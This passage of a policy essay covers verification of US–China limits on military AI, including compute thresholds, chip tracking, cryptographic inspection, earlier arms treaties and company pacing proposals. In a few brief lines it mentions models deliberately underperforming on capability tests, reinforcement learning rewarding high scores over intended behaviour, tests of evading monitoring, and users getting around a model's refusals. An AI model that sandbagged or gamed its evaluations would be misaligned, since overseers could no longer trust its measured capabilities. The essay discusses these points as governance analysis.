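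Visible caution also has limited value in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would rush even if it were sure its rival was careful. Crisis channels are still useful in that case, because even a state determined to win the race gains nothing from a war over a runaway agent.

### Signals that one state can send alone

A government can reassure its rivals without waiting for an agreement. Patell and Guest base their study of American restraint on research about costly signals, which are actions that a government with bad intentions would be less willing to take. They respond to critics who call restraint a concession to adversaries by pointing out that its main benefit to the United States is a lower risk of war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

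It is hard to find a cost that a restrained government would pay and an aggressive one would not. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to either kind of government, and an aggressive one could gain another 20 by later using its AI against China. The restrained government would pay at most 10 to reassure China, but the aggressive one would pay up to 30, so it would match any price the restrained one accepted. Spreading the payments over many years does not help, because both kinds of government owe them whatever they do. A deposit of 25 that the United States loses only if it breaks its promise works better. It costs a restrained government nothing in the end, and it turns the aggressive government's gain of 20 into a loss of 5. The example assumes that everyone knows what an attack would be worth. Without that knowledge, the size of a real deposit would be very hard to set.

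Talking is the least demanding option and words alone prove little, but Patell and Guest still see two uses for regular diplomacy. The United States can learn whether a rival believes its promises before that rival decides to act, and each new administration can renew the promises of the last one. The AI dialogue could serve both purposes even if it never produced an agreement, but only if it met regularly.

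The United States could also build restraint into its AI. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave. A specification could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that the model would refuse to help plan an attack on another state's independence. This would be a weak signal of restraint, since a developer can change the specification, training does not always produce the intended behaviour, and users often find ways around a model's refusals. The Pentagon would also have to accept such a limit, and in 2026 it punished Anthropic for keeping much narrower limits on how it could use Claude.

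A much stronger signal would be to make an attack impossible, for example by ensuring that no American model had the skills to carry one out. Patell and Guest consider this very hard. A model that is good at research might help invent a weapon that works without AI, and a harmless model might help build a more dangerous successor. Rivals would have to confirm that known systems lacked the forbidden skills and that there were no hidden ones. The second task would probably require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States, which goes well beyond anything the two governments have discussed.

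## Verified limits on military AI

Unlike hotlines and advance notices, limits restrict what a state can build, so a state will usually accept one only if it can check that its rivals are complying. Such checks have lapsed even for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Rivals that agreed to AI inspections would be accepting checks on software of a kind they no longer carry out on missiles.

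### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could restrict a use of AI, a weapon, a capability, the computing used to train a model (training compute), or the chips that do the computing.

| Limit on | Example | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| A use | No strike unless a person approves the target | Orders, software logs and how officers behave in real operations |
| A weapon | At most 10,000 drones that choose their own targets | The drones, and the software inside each one |
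| A capability | No model that can break into a power grid by itself | The model's results on secret tests, and evidence that the state has no better model elsewhere |
| Training compute | No training run above 10^26 operations | What every large group of chips has computed, and for how long |
| Chips | At most a million advanced AI chips | Sales records, warehouses, data centres and chip factories |

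A ban on a particular military use of AI targets the danger directly but gives inspectors very little to check. A cap on chips is easier to verify, but it restricts civilian users, such as weather services, as much as militaries. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the underlying dilemma, which is that states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concentrate on chips and model training rather than later uses. One of their reasons is that nobody yet knows how powerful AI will be, and rules on how states produce it should suit a wider range of outcomes than rules on how they use it.

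Limits on capabilities are also hard to verify because a state cannot prove by demonstration that it lacks a capability, as it can prove that it has one. Inspectors usually start from what a state has declared and then search separately for what it has left out.

### Seeing enough, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit arms because monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it helps a rival attack. They find fear of cheating an incomplete explanation on its own, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

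Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to a state that keeps it and 10 to one that cheats undetected, and that a state caught cheating gets nothing because the agreement collapses. The state will comply if the chance of detection is at least 50%. If satellites detected cheating 20% of the time and exposed nothing else, the state would cheat. If unrestricted inspections detected it 90% of the time but exposed weaknesses, at a loss of 6 to the state, it would refuse the agreement. A narrower inspection that detected 60% of cheating and caused a loss of 1 would work. If nobody can devise one, there will be no agreement, even though both sides would have preferred one.

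Iraq shows how verification can fail when inspections also expose a government's security secrets. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an inspector who learned enough to clear Iraq would also have learned how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

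The trade-off is difficult for data centres, but perhaps not hopeless. Satellites can see the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a language model, forecasting the weather or planning air strikes. An inspector who examined the computations could tell, but might also see trade secrets and military data. Even a list of sites is sensitive, because some strategists propose to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage data centres, and the list would identify targets. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in sealed containers that monitoring devices can check without revealing the chips' location. They also advise states to build AI facilities away from other secret sites, which is cheap and would make later inspections less threatening.

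Limits on a drone's targeting software are very hard to verify. An inspector would have to examine the processor and the model stored on it, and this could reveal what objects the drone recognises and which decoys would fool it. The owner could also replace the software overnight, so the inspection would be weak evidence of continued compliance.

Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz recall that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, a test that revealed little else. AI has no equivalent physical test, and researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

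Harack and colleagues consider several ways to check AI weapons anyway:

- The owner could show that the AI has no connection to the trigger. But an automated system elsewhere could still send the order to fire, at least while the radio link held.
- The drone could carry a processor too weak for full autonomy.
- A special chip could display a "fingerprint" of the model it had loaded. This technology is speculative, and the display would probably require physical access to the drone.
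- The owner could lock one approved model to one drone. That would rule out updates, which armed forces need often.

Researchers conclude that states can verify detailed rules on AI weapons only to a very limited degree today, and would still face real limits after five years of serious work. The governments now in Geneva drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons should probably not expect inspections to enforce it.

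### What computing power can and cannot show

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but is busy only 40% of the time. The run then needs

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a developer who wants to finish in that time needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 48 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company.

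Improving algorithms complicate verified limits on military AI. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a developer can get the same result a year later with a sixth of the computing.

| When | Operations for the same result | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10^26 | 32,000 | 48 megawatts |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 8 megawatts |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

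A violator willing to wait would need even fewer chips. One year after signing, 1,300 chips could complete the training in twelve months. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection. A fixed threshold would be outdated before most parliaments had ratified it. It may be outdated already, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

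A model that recognises vehicles in drone video can run on one small board. If training it takes 10^20 operations, a single chip can do the work in about three days, and no conceivable monitoring system would detect it. A state could also adapt a large model that it had trained legally or that someone else had published. Harack and colleagues think rules on such adaptation are nearly impossible to enforce fully once copies of a model have spread.

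Compute monitoring could therefore support advance notice of the largest training runs, a cap on their size that the parties revise often, or a ceiling on a country's total data-centre capacity. It could also help limit how many AI agents a state runs at once, because running millions of copies takes chips too. It could not support a rule about what a drone may attack. Splitting a training run among several smaller sites would make even the feasible limits harder to check. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, so their proposals cover small data centres as well as large ones.

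### Methods of checking

No single method would be enough, but some are much closer to use than others.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | The size of data centres, and some undeclared ones | In use | Cannot reliably see what chips compute |
| Chip records | Who owns how many chips, and where | States could expand existing tracking now | Secret factories, smuggling and powerful gaming chips |
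| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Whether sites and staff match what a state declared | Could start fairly quickly | Visits expose secrets, and people can lie |
| Security features already on chips | Which code ran, without revealing the data | On some leading chips | Needs testing against a government's best hackers |
| New features on chips | Whether a chip has a licence for its task | Years away | Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it |
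| Devices on network cables | A sealed record of the data moving between chips | Possibly months to build, but unproven at scale | Inspectors must confirm that no other cables exist |

Harack and colleagues combine these methods to check a data centre without reading its secrets. Inspectors first confirm that the equipment matches the state's declaration, and monitoring devices then watch for tampering. The chips or network devices produce "cryptographic commitments" as the chips work. These are short strings that tie the state to specific data without revealing it. The inspectors later pick some jobs at random, and the state sends the full data for those jobs to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, test it against the rules, and release only the verdict.

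Random checks work well against routine cheating. If 1% of jobs break the rules, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. But if only one job in a million breaks the rules, the same sample will almost certainly miss it. This matters because somebody could design a cyberweapon with fairly little computing.

The method also covers only chips that inspectors know about, so chip records matter as much as the cryptography. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 would need about 290 days to complete the 10^26-operation run. A year later, with better algorithms, they could get the same result in 48 days.

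Whistleblowers can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States learned of Iraq's concealed weapons work only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. An agreement cannot depend on such luck, and Harack and colleagues would use personnel mainly as a second line of evidence.

Some researchers expect that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker (2025) sets out six layers of verification but warns that the research problems still need significant progress. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for ready-made tools at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. The agency's experience with declarations and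 visits should help with chips but will help less with models, since a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

Verification does not have to be perfect. US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", and defended a missile treaty because it would catch violations well enough. Similarly, British admirals in 1932 knew spies would miss a warship slightly over the permitted weight, but thought a small excess hardly mattered. For military AI, states have not yet worked out how large a hidden training run would have to be to matter.

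### The companies' proposals to pace the frontier

In late 2026, the leading American companies proposed limits of their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation.

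OpenAI responded with a proposal on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and to prove that safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards. States face the same problem when they exercise caution alone.

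The companies disagree about what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score is better, and researchers also call a version of perplexity "loss". Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve, but perplexity still measures a model's performance, however little compute its developer used to train it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores in reply and praised OpenAI for sharing its figures. But he objects that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In his comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reports, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities. The later o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit barring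 models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores instead of doing what people intended.

He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. This is more complete but harder to turn into a treaty, since negotiators could dispute each test. Developers could also train a model to do badly on purpose. Perplexity has practical problems too, since scores depend on how a model divides up text and on the data its developer used, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that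 outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

A neutral data centre could solve part of this problem by testing every company's model on the same secret text. Using the proposed evaluators would also be useful practice, because it would show how much an outsider can learn about a company's work without leaking it.

The proposals are weak limits on military AI. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's text leaves open the questions of enforcement and the role of governments. Slowing frontier AI development would delay better versions of the general-purpose models that armed forces use for analysis, but it would not affect the vehicle-spotting model that takes three days to train. Governments are also unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called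 Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

### What earlier arms control suggests

Past agreements differ in how much the weapons mattered, how easily rivals could count them and what both sides stood to gain.

| Arms | Military value | Ease of counting | Shared interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922–1936 | High | Easy, because shipyards took years to build them in the open | Avoiding a costly naval race | Limits held for over a decade |
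| Aircraft and armies between the world wars | High | Hard, because civilian factories and reservists could switch quickly | Weak, since France feared Germany and Britain feared inspections | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | High | Possible with inspectors | Avoiding a nuclear attack with little warning | Both sides destroyed them, and the treaty lasted until 2019 |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate | Hard, and negotiators took decades to solve it | Wide | A ban with inspections |
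| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low, in the American and British view | Very hard | Wide | A ban without inspections, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |

States agreed to limit warships and missiles despite their high military value because each side could count what the other had. They also accepted a ban on biological weapons that they could not verify, mainly because they thought a rival would gain little by cheating. Targeting software, like aircraft in the 1920s, is both militarily valuable and hard to count. Large training runs fall somewhere between aircraft and warships in how easily they can be counted. They need big, visible sites, but those sites also do civilian work, and the number of chips required keeps falling.

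Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI does worse than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on all eight conditions that he says made arms control possible, including strategic value, verification, the cost of entry and the lack of substitutes. As evidence, he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons.

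The argument is persuasive about military AI as a whole, but narrower limits may still be possible. Military force as a whole would have failed the same tests in 1922, when the naval powers agreed to limit battleships. Barriers to entry also differ enormously between a model that needs 32,000 chips and one that needs a single chip. The drone war shows that two armies already fighting each other will not hold back voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about rivals at peace, and neither side had accepted a limit that the other could check.

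*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues for narrow limits. It predicts that future negotiators will concentrate on capabilities that threaten nuclear deterrents and that rivals can monitor well enough, and on behaviour that could accidentally escalate a crisis. One candidate is a ban on sending AI agents into another state's nuclear command networks. The targeted state would monitor compliance, as crews did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, although it might miss some intrusions or be unable to prove whose agent was responsible. Another candidate is frequent notice of very large training runs, which would give both governments practice in counting them before either had to accept a cap.

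Timing may matter as much as technology. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that changes of leader and social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network. Verification takes years to build, so governments would have to start well before they were ready to negotiate.

### Export controls as a limit without consent

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions limit China without requiring its agreement or inspectors on its territory.

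Export controls on advanced chips have probably made Chinese AI progress slower and more expensive, though nobody can say by how much, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek then trained competitive models on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first version of the rules. The controls can have little effect on targeting software that needs one chip for three days.

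Export controls have had a mixed effect on diplomacy. In October 2025, after Washington extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Each side suspended its new measure within weeks, so the restrictions caused a confrontation but then gave both sides something to trade. The two governments began their AI dialogue in 2026 while many chip controls were still in force. But Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips now and coordinate with it eventually, which makes it easy for Beijing to dismiss the whole plan as containment.

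Export controls also complicate verification because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which American sales records cannot cover. The United States could sell more chips to China in return for regular reports on where they are, which might help both sides. But China may not trust a chip that sends out information about its owner. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing would more easily accept a simple device on a network cable, which engineers from both countries could build together and take apart.
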